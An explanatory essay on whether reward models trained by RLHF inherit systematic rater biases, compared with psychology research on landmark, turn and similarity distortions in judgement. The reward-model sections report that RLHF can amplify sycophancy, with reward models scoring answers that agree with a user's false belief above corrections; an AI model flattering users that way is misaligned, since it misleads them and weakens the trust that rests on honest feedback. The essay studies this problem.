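# Reference-point and salience distortions in human ratings of AI outputs, and whether reward models inherit them

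## What is being compared, and what would it mean for a reward model to inherit a bias?

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots pay people, called raters, to judge the systems' answers, and use the judgements to train later versions. Some of the raters' mistakes are haphazard, but others are consistent across raters, such as favouring the longer answer. Psychologists have found similarly regular errors in a much older field, the study of how people judge distance, where landmarks and turns distort estimates. It is an open question whether the two kinds of error have a common cause, and what happens to the raters' errors once a machine learns from the ratings.

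Suppose a walker takes two 600-metre routes across a town, one nearly straight and one with eight corners, and afterwards says that the winding route was longer. Psychologists call this the route-angularity effect, and measuring the routes would show that the walker is wrong. It is less clear how general the effect is. Chen, Schütt and Ma (2026), in *Not Seeing Straight*, note that people perceived zigzag paths as longer than straight paths of equal length in some earlier studies and as shorter in others.

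A rater comparing two answers to a factual question might prefer three tidy paragraphs that reach the wrong answer to a single sentence that gives the right one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one, and some with only a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with none. Because participants judged one answer at a time rather than choosing between two, the result makes the rater's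 mistake plausible but does not demonstrate it.

### From ratings to a reward model

Developers usually train systems on human ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer starts with a language model that has already learned to imitate good example answers. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. Developers rely on these pairwise comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The developer then uses many comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer, which chooses words, has been replaced with one that outputs a score. Finally,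 the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the original model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, gives only Jacob Zuma's name. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was the up-to-date one. It was also longer, more polite and more cautious. A pairwise comparison records only which answer won, so a reward model cannot learn from this pair alone which of those properties made the rater prefer it.

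A rater supplies choices and the reward model has to supply numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt. Equal scores give a 50% chance that a rater chooses A. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The score difference, r(A) − r(B), equals the log odds of choosing A, which is the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. Because the predictions depend only on score differences, adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change them.

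The Bradley–Terry model places the answers to a prompt at points along a line, and the distance between two points determines how reliably raters prefer one answer to the other. These distances add up. If A beats B 73% of the time (a distance of 1) and B beats C 88% of the time (a distance of 2), then A must beat C about 95% of the time (a distance of 3). The distance between A and B is also the same whichever answer the rater reads first. Experiments with landmarks show that human estimates of physical distance do not always follow rules like these. The formula therefore gives a formal basis for comparing distance estimates with ratings of answers, but whether raters' minds work similarly in both cases needs its own evidence.

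Unlike a metre, a unit of score depends on how consistently raters choose. A gap of one unit means that raters prefer the higher-scored answer 73% of the time. If they become careless, so that every gap has half its former influence on their choices, the 73% drops to 62% and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.5, although neither answer has changed.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number captures them, only the difference between two scores matters, and each comparison is independent of the others and of who made it. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, and warns against reading a reward model as an absolute measuring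 device. Some failures matter more here because no set of single scores can represent certain rating distortions.

### Noise and bias

Suppose raters find two answers equally good, so each wins half the time. In a small batch of ratings, the win rate will differ from 50% by chance. The typical error is 5 percentage points with 100 independent comparisons and half a point with 10,000. This error is random noise, so collecting more ratings reduces it.

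Now suppose that a fifth of the ratings come from people whose working conditions push them 15 percentage points towards one of the two answers. The average moves from 50% to 53% and stays there however many ratings the company buys, so the bias is systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses these figures to illustrate how stress among raters might affect the data. The paper proposes this effect but does not measure it, though the same arithmetic applies to any consistent bias. In a Bradley–Terry model, the shift to 53% gives the favoured answer a score advantage of about 0.12.

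Hiring more raters from the same pool reduces noise less than one might think. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters, in groups of 200 whose judgements are mildly correlated (0.1) within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes the raters' shared bias harder to estimate but doesn't change its size. Agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right either, since people who share a bias will agree with each other.

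Standard reward-model training does not account for these distortions. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that the usual model attributes every departure from a rater's real preference to uniform random noise, so it treats a consistent bias as information about quality. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a version of this for raters who favour answers that agree with the user. Even with unlimited ratings and a reward model that can assign any scores, the agreeing answers get a higher average score if the raters' log odds favour them on average. This holds provided that one score per answer can reproduce the raters' choices. A post from the UK's AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, makes the same distinction between noise and bias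 for debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. It observes that enough sampling can overcome noise in human answers, but that where people are systematically wrong, the procedure has to ask them different questions.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, which is a bias of 0.41 in log odds. An experimenter can score the same pairs with a reward model trained on those raters' choices and measure the average gap between the longer and shorter answers. The two numbers are on the same scale if the reward model is calibrated, meaning for example that raters choose the higher-scored answer in 73% of new pairs with a score gap of 1. Four things could have happened to the bias.

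| Outcome | Reward model's lean towards length | If the developer retrains on ratings without the lean |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | about 0.41 | it disappears |
| Weakened | between 0 and 0.41 | whatever was left disappears |
| Amplified | above 0.41 | it disappears |
| Came from elsewhere | any size, possibly 0.41 | it stays |

The size of a reward model's bias can't show whether the model inherited it from the raters, because a bias from another source may happen to match theirs. Distinguishing these cases requires the retraining in the table's right-hand column, which takes much more work than measuring an existing reward model. Shapira and colleagues, for example, scored answers to questions in which the user had a false belief. For roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, public reward models gave a higher average score to answers that went along with the belief than to answers that corrected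 it. Raters who like agreement could have caused this, but there is no matching figure for how the original raters would have judged the same answers, and the result on its own is consistent with every row of the table.

"Elsewhere" usually means the base model, the language model from which the developer builds the reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on two small base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, with identical ratings and settings. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as one asking for the greatest thing ever. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma version did, and words about love and relationships lower. The two base models' word probabilities already differed in the same way before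 any training on ratings. Training on more ratings narrowed the difference, which had mostly disappeared at around 100,000 comparisons. Another pair of Gemma and Llama reward models, which other researchers had trained by a method that preserves more of the base model, still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a second example, in which reward models rank text from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do, whichever set of ratings they learned from. These two findings make it unsafe to assume that a reward model's bias came from its raters just because the raters share it, though neither finding concerns length or reference points.

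A proper test therefore needs two comparisons, one that changes only the ratings and one that changes only the base model. Part of a reward model's bias may well come from each. Base models learn from human writing, and Horter and colleagues note that language models tend to pick up human cognitive biases at that stage as well as in later training. A reward model can therefore have a human bias that did not come from its raters.

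"Amplified" refers here only to the reward model, which is all the table covers. The last step of RLHF can also enlarge a bias that the reward model merely passed on. In an idealised version of that step, a score advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. The odds rise by 13% when λ is 1 and more than triple when it is 0.1. A chatbot may then show a far stronger lean than any rater did, even though its reward model did not amplify the bias.

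### The missing true value

The walker's error is the estimate minus 600 metres, but an answer to a prompt often has no correct value to compare a rating with. Steyvers and colleagues' readers can be called overconfident because the trivia and exam questions in that study have right answers, which most of what people ask a chatbot does not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, and that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Averaging over many raters does not supply the missing standard either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the score from pooled comparisons depends on who did the rating and how the developer combined their choices, and is not a neutral human preference. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and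 colleagues call the worst cases "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Horter and colleagues assume that each rater has a true preference, which bias hides and a better method might recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that such a preference always exists. Survey researchers have found that some people give nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart, and raters faced with an unfamiliar question about values may likewise make up a view on the spot. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from safety data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer reflect stable preferences. When a rater has no stable preference, however, it doesn't make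 sense to call the rating distorted.

Researchers have some ways around this. They can use only questions with known answers, though these aren't representative of what raters judge. They can also look for contradictions, which don't require knowing which answer is better. If a rater prefers A when A comes first and B when B comes first, the order has affected the choice. Finally, they can seek better judgements. A reader of the AI Security Institute's post asked how anyone could check the rate of human error without true answers, and part of the reply was that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply more accurate answers.

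Another method is to compare counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature. This works well when the feature clearly has no bearing on quality. It is harder to apply to length, because the extra sentences in a longer answer may be padding or may be what the user needed, and a preference for them is a bias only to the extent that they add nothing. Someone has to judge whether they add anything before the measurement starts, and that person can make the same errors as the raters.

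## How do landmarks and turns distort judged distance?

Most ratings have no true value to check against, but physical distance can be measured, so psychologists can tell whether people overestimate or underestimate it. *Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (Tversky, 1992) reviews experiments in which these errors were systematic, rather than the random noise that fading memory alone would produce. People tend to err in the same direction, which depends on what the place contains and how the researcher words the question.

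In this literature, a cognitive map is whatever knowledge of a place a person draws on when answering. Tversky uses the term without assuming that people have a picture in their heads or that their knowledge forms a coherent whole.

### Landmarks and the direction of the question

Sadalla, Burroughs and Staplin (1980) identified landmarks on the Arizona State University campus from students' ratings of how familiar places were and how well they knew the locations. Students then estimated distances between landmarks and ordinary buildings, with the landmark as the reference point in some questions (how far is this building from the landmark?) and the building in others (how far is the landmark from this building?). They judged the distance to be shorter when the landmark was the reference point.

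Suppose students judge a bicycle shed to be 90 metres from the library, but the library to be 110 metres from the shed (the figures are invented). This is a distance asymmetry, and it differs from simply judging a distance to be too long or too short. Distances that are all wrong can still fit together on a map, but no map can show the shed and the library as both 90 and 110 metres apart.

Tversky expects that the asymmetry would probably vanish if one person were asked both questions together, because everyone knows that a distance is the same in both directions and would adjust their answers to match. If so, researchers can detect the asymmetry only by asking the two questions separately, and the people whose answers produce it may not notice anything wrong.

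People's tendency to group buildings together can explain why the shed seems near the library, but not why the answer depends on the direction of the question. Hirtle and Jonides (1985) worked out how individual people in Ann Arbor, Michigan, mentally grouped the town's well-known buildings, partly by closeness and partly by function. The same people remembered distances within a group as shorter than equal distances between groups. An ordinary building may well belong to a nearby landmark's group, which would make the two seem close. But they share a group whichever of them the question starts from, so grouping should shorten estimates in both directions equally.

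*Symmetry and Asymmetry of Human Spatial Memory* (McNamara and Diwadkar, 1997) reports six experiments on when the asymmetry appears. Participants estimated straight-line distances on maps they had just learned or between buildings on their own campus. Their estimates were often asymmetric between a landmark and a neighbouring ordinary place, but typically symmetric between other pairs.

That pattern counts against two older explanations. One is that each place has a fixed bias, so that distances measured from a library, for example, might seem short whatever the other place is. That bias should also appear between the library and buildings far away, but those estimates were mostly symmetric. The other is that the error arises during recall, when people fill the gaps in a vague memory with what they know about places of that kind. McNamara and Diwadkar found that their results did not fit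 the predictions of models of this second type either.

McNamara and Diwadkar proposed a contextual scaling model instead, which they summarise in *Spatial Memory and Spatial Judgment*. A person retrieves the distance from long-term memory and then scales it in working memory, which holds the few things a person has in mind at one moment. The place that prompts the retrieval sets the scale. Landmarks are better prompts than ordinary places, so they set a larger scale, which makes a short distance seem smaller.

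As an invented example, suppose the student has stored a single distance of 100 metres between the shed and the library. Thinking of the library brings to mind an area 500 metres across, while thinking of the shed brings to mind one only 250 metres across. The same 100 metres is a fifth of the width of the library's area and two fifths of the width of the shed's. If this proportion affects the student's answer even slightly, the shed will seem closer to the library than the library does to the shed.

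The model accounted for most of the data from the six experiments, including cases in which the asymmetry reversed when the context changed. Those reversals are probably the best evidence for the model, because they should not occur if a landmark simply shortened every distance measured from it.

The person judging a distance can be a reference point, just as a landmark can. In *An asymmetry between distance estimates made to and from a target*, Bosch and Trope found in three experiments that people judge the distance from a target to themselves as shorter than the distance from themselves to the target. The difference persisted even when people could use a fixed object as an anchor for every estimate. It was larger when the target was a man-made object than when it was a human avatar, perhaps because another person, even a virtual one, can also serve as a reference point.

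### A coast as a reference point

Holyoak and Mah (1982) studied how an imagined viewpoint affects judged distance. Their 80 students, also in Ann Arbor, judged distances among seven US cities that lie roughly on a west-east line: San Francisco, Salt Lake City, Denver, Kansas City, Indianapolis, Pittsburgh and New York. Some students imagined themselves on the Pacific coast, some on the Atlantic coast, and others had no assigned viewpoint. According to Tversky's account, students exaggerated the distances between cities near their imagined position relative to the distances between cities far from it.

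The students all lived in Michigan and were randomly assigned a coast to imagine, so the difference between the groups came from the instruction and not from where they had lived or what they knew. A sentence of instructions was enough to produce something like the cartoon of a New Yorker's view of America, in which Manhattan fills half the page, although the cartoon suggests that such a view takes a lifetime in New York.

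In Holyoak and Mah's model, the response to two cities i and j depends on

f(distance of i from the reference point) − f(distance of j from the reference point)

where f is a function that keeps rising but rises ever more slowly. One such function is f(x) = ln(1 + x). Cities 1 and 2 units from the reference point then differ by ln 3 − ln 2, which is 0.41. Cities 8 and 9 units away differ by ln 10 − ln 9, or 0.11. Both pairs are one unit apart, yet the nearer pair seems almost four times as far apart. The logarithm is only an example. With a square root the figures are 0.41 and 0.17, which is a milder distortion of the same kind.

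Now put the cities on a line 10 units long with a coast at each end, and judge the same gaps from both ends.

| Position of the two cities, in units from the Pacific | Gap judged from the Pacific | Gap judged from the Atlantic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 4.5 and 5.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.11 | 0.41 |

Averaging the two groups doesn't cancel the distortion. The average gap is 0.26 at either end of the country and 0.17 in the middle, so the pooled map has two stretched coasts and a shrunken interior, which matches no single student's view of the country.

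The campus students and the map students could both be said to have given too much weight to a reference point, but the two effects are different. In Holyoak and Mah's model, swapping i and j changes only the sign of the difference, so Denver is as far from Kansas City as Kansas City is from Denver. The gaps also add up, so the gap from Denver to Kansas City plus the gap from Kansas City to Indianapolis equals the gap from Denver to Indianapolis. The cities therefore still fit on a line, with uneven spacing. A landmark asymmetry can't be represented on a line because it gives the same pair of places two different distances. A formula for it must also depend on which of the two places is the reference point.

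The Bradley–Terry model also places items at points on a line, so it can represent local stretching as long as the reference point stays fixed, but it can't represent asymmetry in judged distances.

Each effect also needs its own test. Reversing the question reveals an asymmetry but not local stretching, which can be revealed by moving the reference point and asking about the same pair. Readers could easily mistake two descriptions of Holyoak and Mah's experiment for opposite findings. McNamara and Diwadkar cite it to support the claim that people underestimate short distances in the context of landmarks, while Tversky reads it as showing that people exaggerate distances near their viewpoint. The descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, because one compares the same gap under two reference points and the other compares near gaps with far ones.

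### Why a path with more turns seems longer

Sadalla and Magel (1980) compared two paths of the same length, 60.96 metres (200 feet), one with two turns and the other with seven. People who had walked them remembered the path with seven turns as longer, a result called the route-angularity effect.

The effect extends beyond laboratory paths to memory for real towns. In Byrne's work, people overestimated the lengths of routes with several major bends relative to other routes. They also overestimated routes in the town centre and short routes, although the result for short routes may have been an artefact of the experiment. In a second experiment, 30 residents of Cambridge drew the angles at which pairs of local roads met. The real angles were either 60–70° or 110–120°, but people drew nearly all of them close to 90°.

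Tversky suggests that turns should affect judged distance because people don't seem to perceive the length of a route directly, particularly when they can't see all of it at once. Instead, they rely on things that usually increase with length, such as the number of turns, the number of junctions, the amount of clutter and how much they remember about the route. Each is a reasonable guide on average but misleads when it is high for a short route.

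Psychologists have proposed several more specific explanations. The storage explanation is that each corner adds something to remember, and people take a fuller memory as a sign of a longer path. The effort explanation is that turning takes time and attention, which people mistake for distance. The segmentation explanation is that people divide a route at its corners and use the corners as markers when they estimate its length.

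The scaling explanation extends segmentation by supposing that people judge each piece of a path separately, underestimate long pieces relative to short ones, and add up the results. Sadalla and Magel's path with two turns has three pieces averaging 20.3 metres, and their path with seven turns has eight pieces averaging 7.6 metres. If judged length grows as the 0.9 power of real length (an exponent chosen only for illustration) and the pieces within each path are equal, the judged total for the seven-turn path is (8/3)^0.1 times that for the two-turn path, or about 10% longer, even if the walker counts and adds the pieces correctly.

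The curve in this calculation has the same general shape as Holyoak and Mah's f, steep at first and then flatter. In the coast judgments, a single reference point stretches the judged distances near it, while each corner of a winding path restarts the curve at its steep end, as if the corner were a new reference point. This similarity is mathematical and doesn't establish that the same mental process is at work in both cases.

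The storage explanation predicts that anything memorable along a path, not only a turn, should make the path seem longer. The effort explanation predicts that the effect should shrink when the experimenter equalises the time and work that two routes require. The scaling explanation, at least in its simple form, doesn't require memory to fail, because the effect would occur even in someone who remembered every piece perfectly but judged long pieces too short.

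Hutcheson and Wedell (2009), in *Moderating the route angularity effect in a virtual environment*, tested the role of memory directly. Participants steered through virtual paths of varying length with zero, two or seven turns. After every three paths, they marked the relative lengths on a scale. Some had a greater memory load while steering, and some did another spatial task between the last path and the estimates. Both made the route-angularity effect larger.

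Hutcheson and Wedell conclude that people keep a fine-grained memory of a path's length and a coarse memory of how many turns it had. When the fine-grained memory is poor, people rely more on the turns. Suppose two paths are both 60 metres long, and someone judging by turns alone would guess 50 metres for one and 80 for the other. A person who gives 80% of the weight to an accurate memory of length will answer 58 and 64 metres. If that memory deteriorates and its weight falls to 50%, the answers become 55 and 70. The difference grows from 6 to 15 metres, even though the person's beliefs about turns haven't changed.

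On this account, people use the number of turns as a rule of thumb for judging distance, and they rely on it more when they have less other information. Even people told in advance that they will have to estimate distances show the effect if learning the routes loads their memory heavily enough.

### Where the effect disappears or reverses

Until 2004 nobody had demonstrated the route-angularity effect in school-age children. In *The influence of turns on distance cognition*, Jansen-Osmann and Wiedenbauer (2004) suspected that the design of earlier experiments might explain this. They had 11-year-olds explore two virtual routes of equal length with different numbers of turns, and the turns did affect the children's distance estimates. In a second experiment, each child explored only one route, and the effect disappeared. In a third experiment, adults who could not compare the routes' turns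 also judged the routes equally long.

Most of the explanations above don't easily account for this. If corners add memories, effort or extra pieces to a path, they should do so even for someone who has walked only that path, so the group with the winding route should give longer estimates on average. The result fits better with the idea that people use turns to tell routes apart. Someone who has explored two routes and remembers neither length well notices that one had more corners and concludes that it was longer, while someone who has explored only one route can't tell whether its number of corners is large or small. Hutcheson and Wedell's participants also judged paths in sets of three, so they always had other paths for comparison.

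I would be too strong to conclude that turns have no effect at all without a comparison.

People vary widely in their estimates, in metres, of the same distance. A comparison between two groups is therefore much less sensitive than a comparison within one person, and a study that compares groups could miss a small effect.

Other features of a path can even make it seem shorter. In *Distraction shrinks space*, Sargent, Zacks and colleagues (2013) guided blindfolded people along two sides of a right-angled triangle while they recited nonsense syllables. On some trials, one side had gates across it, made from car antennas that bent as the person walked past. Afterwards, people either showed each side's length with their hands or tried to walk straight back to the start. They remembered the sides with gates as shorter, though the difference was statistically significant only when they answered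 with their hands.

The storage explanation predicts the opposite, because a side with gates has more in it to remember. Sargent and colleagues link the result to a known effect of distraction, that people remember a path as shorter when they do another task while walking it. In a room-sized space that people expect to navigate, the gates may have interrupted their tracking of how far they had gone. The experiment undermines the broad idea that every memorable feature increases remembered distance, but it doesn't challenge the route-angularity effect, because gates are not turns.

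Chen and colleagues (2026) tested judgments of path length without requiring participants to remember the path. Participants compared the length of a zigzag with that of a straight line, while the researchers varied the zigzag's length, number of segments and total angle. People overestimated the length of mildly zigzag paths and underestimated that of strongly zigzag ones. When the researchers repeated an earlier study that had used only right angles, they found only overestimation, as their model predicted, because those paths were all mildly zigzag. Earlier studies could therefore disagree about the direction of the error and all be correct.

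Their model combines three noisy cues: the true length, the distance between the two ends, and the square root of the area of the smallest convex outline that encloses the path. An example suggests why a mild bend makes a path look longer. If a straight 10-metre path is bent by 20 degrees in the middle, its ends are 9.85 metres apart, only 0.15 metres closer than before, but the square root of the enclosed area rises from 0 to about 2.1 metres. The bent path will look longer unless the observer gives the area very little weight. In a tightly folded path, the ends can be very close together, which lowers the estimate. This reversal may not happen when people walk the path, because they don't see the whole shape at once.

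A study of a familiar place offers only weak evidence that turns increase judged distance. In *Distortions in Spatial Mental Representation Affect Sketch Maps in Young Adults*, Lopez and Bosco (2022) asked 200 students at the University of Bari to mark three campus landmarks in an empty box, keeping the distances in proportion. The routes between the landmarks had zero, one and two turns. Students tended to overestimate the distance with two turns relative to the other two, but the effects were small (0.10 and 0.12 on a scale where 0.3 counts as medium), and the distances with zero and one turn did not differ significantly. The route with two turns was also the longest in reality, so the study cannot separate the effect of turns from that of length. Lopez and Bosco acknowledge that travel time might also have contributed.

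### A detour with the same number of turns

Other properties of a route besides its turns also affect judged distance. In *Contracted time and expanded space*, Brunec, Javadi and colleagues (2017) built a virtual town where participants delivered pizzas from a fixed starting point. Some routes were roughly L-shaped and led away from the pizzeria, while others were U-shaped and ended fairly close to it after a long drive. Participants then estimated the travel time and the straight-line distance from the pizzeria to each destination.

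In the first experiment, 23 people overestimated straight-line distances by an average factor of 1.63 on L-shaped routes and 2.04 on U-shaped ones. But the two kinds of route differed in other ways, including how often people drove past the destinations. Brunec and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 20 new people, in which they equalised the number of turns, moved the destinations to junctions and collected all the estimates after the driving. The average factors rose to 2.02 for L-shaped routes and 3.0 for U-shaped ones.

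The routes had the same number of turns, so this result is not another example of the route-angularity effect. Participants also judged direct distance rather than road length. The U-shaped route required a longer drive to destinations equally far away in a straight line, and the overestimation depended partly on the length of the drive. People may have let that length influence their estimates of the direct distance. This would fit older findings, which Tversky lists, that people overestimate the straight-line distance between two points when a barrier or detour lies between them.

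Estimates varied widely between participants. In the second experiment, the standard deviations were 2.07 for the L-shaped routes and 2.81 for the U-shaped ones, about as large as the averages, even after the researchers excluded three people with very high estimates. The difference between route shapes is more informative than the factor of 2 or 3, because each participant judged both shapes. With this much variation, comparisons between separate groups can be imprecise, as in the experiments where each person explored a single route.

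Participants overestimated distance but underestimated travel time. On drives of equal length, which took about 35 seconds, their time estimates averaged 81% of the true time on L-shaped routes and 73% on U-shaped ones. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple effort explanation in which people infer distance from how long the journey seemed.

Brunec and colleagues also argue that the overall pattern does not fit people using one internal map to judge both time and distance, since a uniformly stretched map should lengthen both estimates. However, one misplaced point could produce both of the additional errors on U-shaped routes. Once the road has turned back towards the pizzeria, a destination further from the pizzeria comes earlier on the road, so someone who places it too far away should also expect a shorter drive.

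### Is the error in the map or in the judging?

Tversky asks whether distortions like these come from what people remember or from how they use those memories to answer a question. Changing the question could in principle separate the two, because a wrong mental map should produce matching errors on every question that draws on it, while errors in judgment should vary with the question. Tversky considers them hard to separate in practice, because researchers see only answers, and every answer involves both memory and judgment.

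Tversky tentatively separates errors that arise while people take in and store a scene from errors that come from the procedures they use in judging. When people take in a scene, they relate each thing to something else, such as a landmark, a neighbouring object or the north–south axis, and remember it as closer to that thing or better aligned with it than it is. Most of her Stanford students, for example, thought Berkeley was east of Stanford, when it is slightly west. They seemed to have mentally rotated San Francisco Bay, which runs diagonally, until it ran north to south. She puts the landmark effect in the first group, and the effects of an imagined viewpoint, barriers, turns and clutter in the second.

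The evidence that distortion arises when people judge distances, rather than when they learn locations, is strongest for the imagined coasts. Holyoak and Mah's students had learned where the cities were long before the experiment. The instruction to imagine a coast changed their answers, though it can't have altered what they had learned.

For landmarks, the later evidence goes against Tversky's division. In McNamara and Diwadkar's model, the stored distance can be symmetric, and the asymmetry arises when the person scales it to answer a particular question. The asymmetry can reverse with context, which supports this model. Tversky's expectation that people would give symmetric answers if asked about both directions at once also supports it, because someone who had stored only an asymmetric distance would have to override it.

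It is harder to tell at which stage turns distort judged distance. Hutcheson and Wedell's extra task enlarged the effect even though it came after participants had finished the paths, so at least part of the error arises after the walking. They propose that both storage and judgment contribute, because the memory of length deteriorates and people then compensate with a misleading rule. The zigzag experiment adds perception as a third possibility, because its participants made systematic errors when comparing lines by eye, without having to remember a path.

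Lopez and Bosco favour the view that the errors arise in storage, specifically when people first take in the information. They reason that most earlier studies asked for estimates in words or numbers, which might themselves cause errors, and that similar errors appear when people mark positions on paper. Their other experiment supports this similarity. When 260 students placed London, Paris and Amsterdam in a box, they exaggerated the two distances that cross the sea relative to the one between Paris and Amsterdam. Finding the same error in both kinds of task makes it less likely that words or numbers are the cause. But marking a position from memory is also a judgement, so the error could still arise at that point rather than in storage.

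People may not have a single mental map of a town that could be right or wrong. They know the town from separate walks, directions, printed maps and general ideas about how towns are laid out, and they have little reason to check these against each other until someone asks. Tversky concludes that the pieces may contradict one another so badly that "cognitive maps may be impossible figures", like drawings of staircases that could not be built.

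## Do the same distortions appear in judgements that are not about space?

People talk about likeness as if it were distance, so that two political parties can be close on tax or far apart on immigration. Psychologists built the same idea into their theories. They represented things as points in a space and used the distance between two points to stand for how different the things seem. Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, objected that people judge similarity differently in the two directions, much as the Arizona students judged distances to and from landmarks differently. (Barbara Tversky, whose review of cognitive maps features in the previous section, is a different psychologist.)

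### Why North Korea seems more like China than China like North Korea

In *Studies of Similarity*, Tversky and Gati asked 77 Israeli students to rate how similar the first country in each of 21 pairs was to the second, on a scale from 1 to 20. Another 77 students rated the same pairs in reverse order. One country in each pair was more prominent than the other, as a separate group of students had confirmed. North Korea's similarity to China received an average rating of about 14.2, while China's similarity to North Korea received 13.1. Across all the pairs, ratings were 0.42 points higher when the more prominent country was the referent, the country to which the other was compared.

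Tversky explains the difference with a formula called the contrast model:

similarity of a to b = θ f(shared features) − α f(features of a only) − β f(features of b only)

Here f is the total salience of a set of features, and θ, α and β are weights. Tversky assumes that people pay more attention to the subject of a comparison (a) than to the referent (b), so α is larger than β. Suppose the features the two countries share have a salience of 12, China's distinctive features 10 and North Korea's 4, and θ, α and β are 1, 0.8 and 0.4 (these numbers are invented). The similarity of North Korea to China is then 12 − 3.2 − 4 = 4.8, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 12 − 8 − 1.6 = 2.4. The second is lower because China's many distinctive features count for more when China is the subject.

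A distance must be the same in both directions, so no arrangement of points can reproduce these ratings. Distances must also obey the triangle inequality, which means that a route through a third point can't be shorter than the direct one. Tversky doubts that similarity obeys this rule either. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. This objection is weaker than the one from asymmetry. A rating scale has no natural zero, so we can add the same constant to every difference, which can remove a violation of the triangle inequality but not an asymmetry. For example, differences of 2, 3 and 9 break the rule because 9 is more than 2 + 3, but adding 5 to each gives 7, 8 and 14, which obey it.

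The contrast model and the leading explanation of landmark effects differ, testably, on whether asymmetry depends on how close or similar the two items are. If the salience of a set of features is the sum of its parts, the two similarities differ by (α − β) × (f(b) − f(a)), where f(a) and f(b) are the total salience of each item. The shared features cancel out, so the asymmetry should be as large for two countries with little in common as for two similar ones. On campus maps, however, McNamara and Diwadkar found asymmetries mainly between landmarks and their neighbours.

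Two of the 21 country pairs look more like the formula than like the campus results. Students saw England and Jordan as very different, but they rated Jordan's similarity to England above 6 and England's similarity to Jordan just under 5. Syria and the Soviet Union show a gap at least as large. Two pairs are weak evidence, but they are a reason to doubt that one theory explains both asymmetries.

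### How reliable is the asymmetry?

Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to extend the finding but could not reproduce it. They had 84 American students rate pairs of animals and pairs of countries, including five of the original country pairs, on a scale from 1 to 9. When students rated only these two kinds of pair, the countries averaged 5.48 with the prominent country as the referent and 5.39 with it as the subject. The animals averaged 4.88 in both orders. A second experiment used 30 more varied pairs, such as a zebra and a skunk, and also found no reliable asymmetry.

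Students in the second experiment paid more attention to the subject, as the contrast model assumes, but this didn't change their ratings. When they listed the features that came to mind while judging similarity, the group named an average of 57 distinctive features for each subject and 51 for each referent.

Aguilar and Medin finally obtained an asymmetry by having each person rate a pair in one direction and then immediately in the other. Ratings averaged 4.22 with the prominent item as the referent and 3.97 with it as the subject, and the difference appeared in 9 of 12 pairs. Barbara Tversky, however, expected the asymmetry for landmarks to vanish if one person answered both questions together. Both could be right. Similarity, unlike distance, can differ by direction, so hearing both questions may prompt people to look for a difference.

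Tasks without a rating scale have given more consistent results. Amos Tversky and Yoav Cohen flashed pairs of block letters on a noisy screen and asked 32 people whether they were the same. One letter was a standard the person knew in advance. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained all the lines of the other letter (an F compared with a standard E, for example), and 12.4% of the time when the letters swapped roles. Tversky also reanalysed an older study in which 598 people heard pairs of Morse code signals. Of the 555 pairs with signals of different lengths, people confused 336 more often when the shorter signal came first and 181 more often when the longer one did. These responses are errors because the signals were different, so they are harder to attribute to how people interpret the phrase "similar to".

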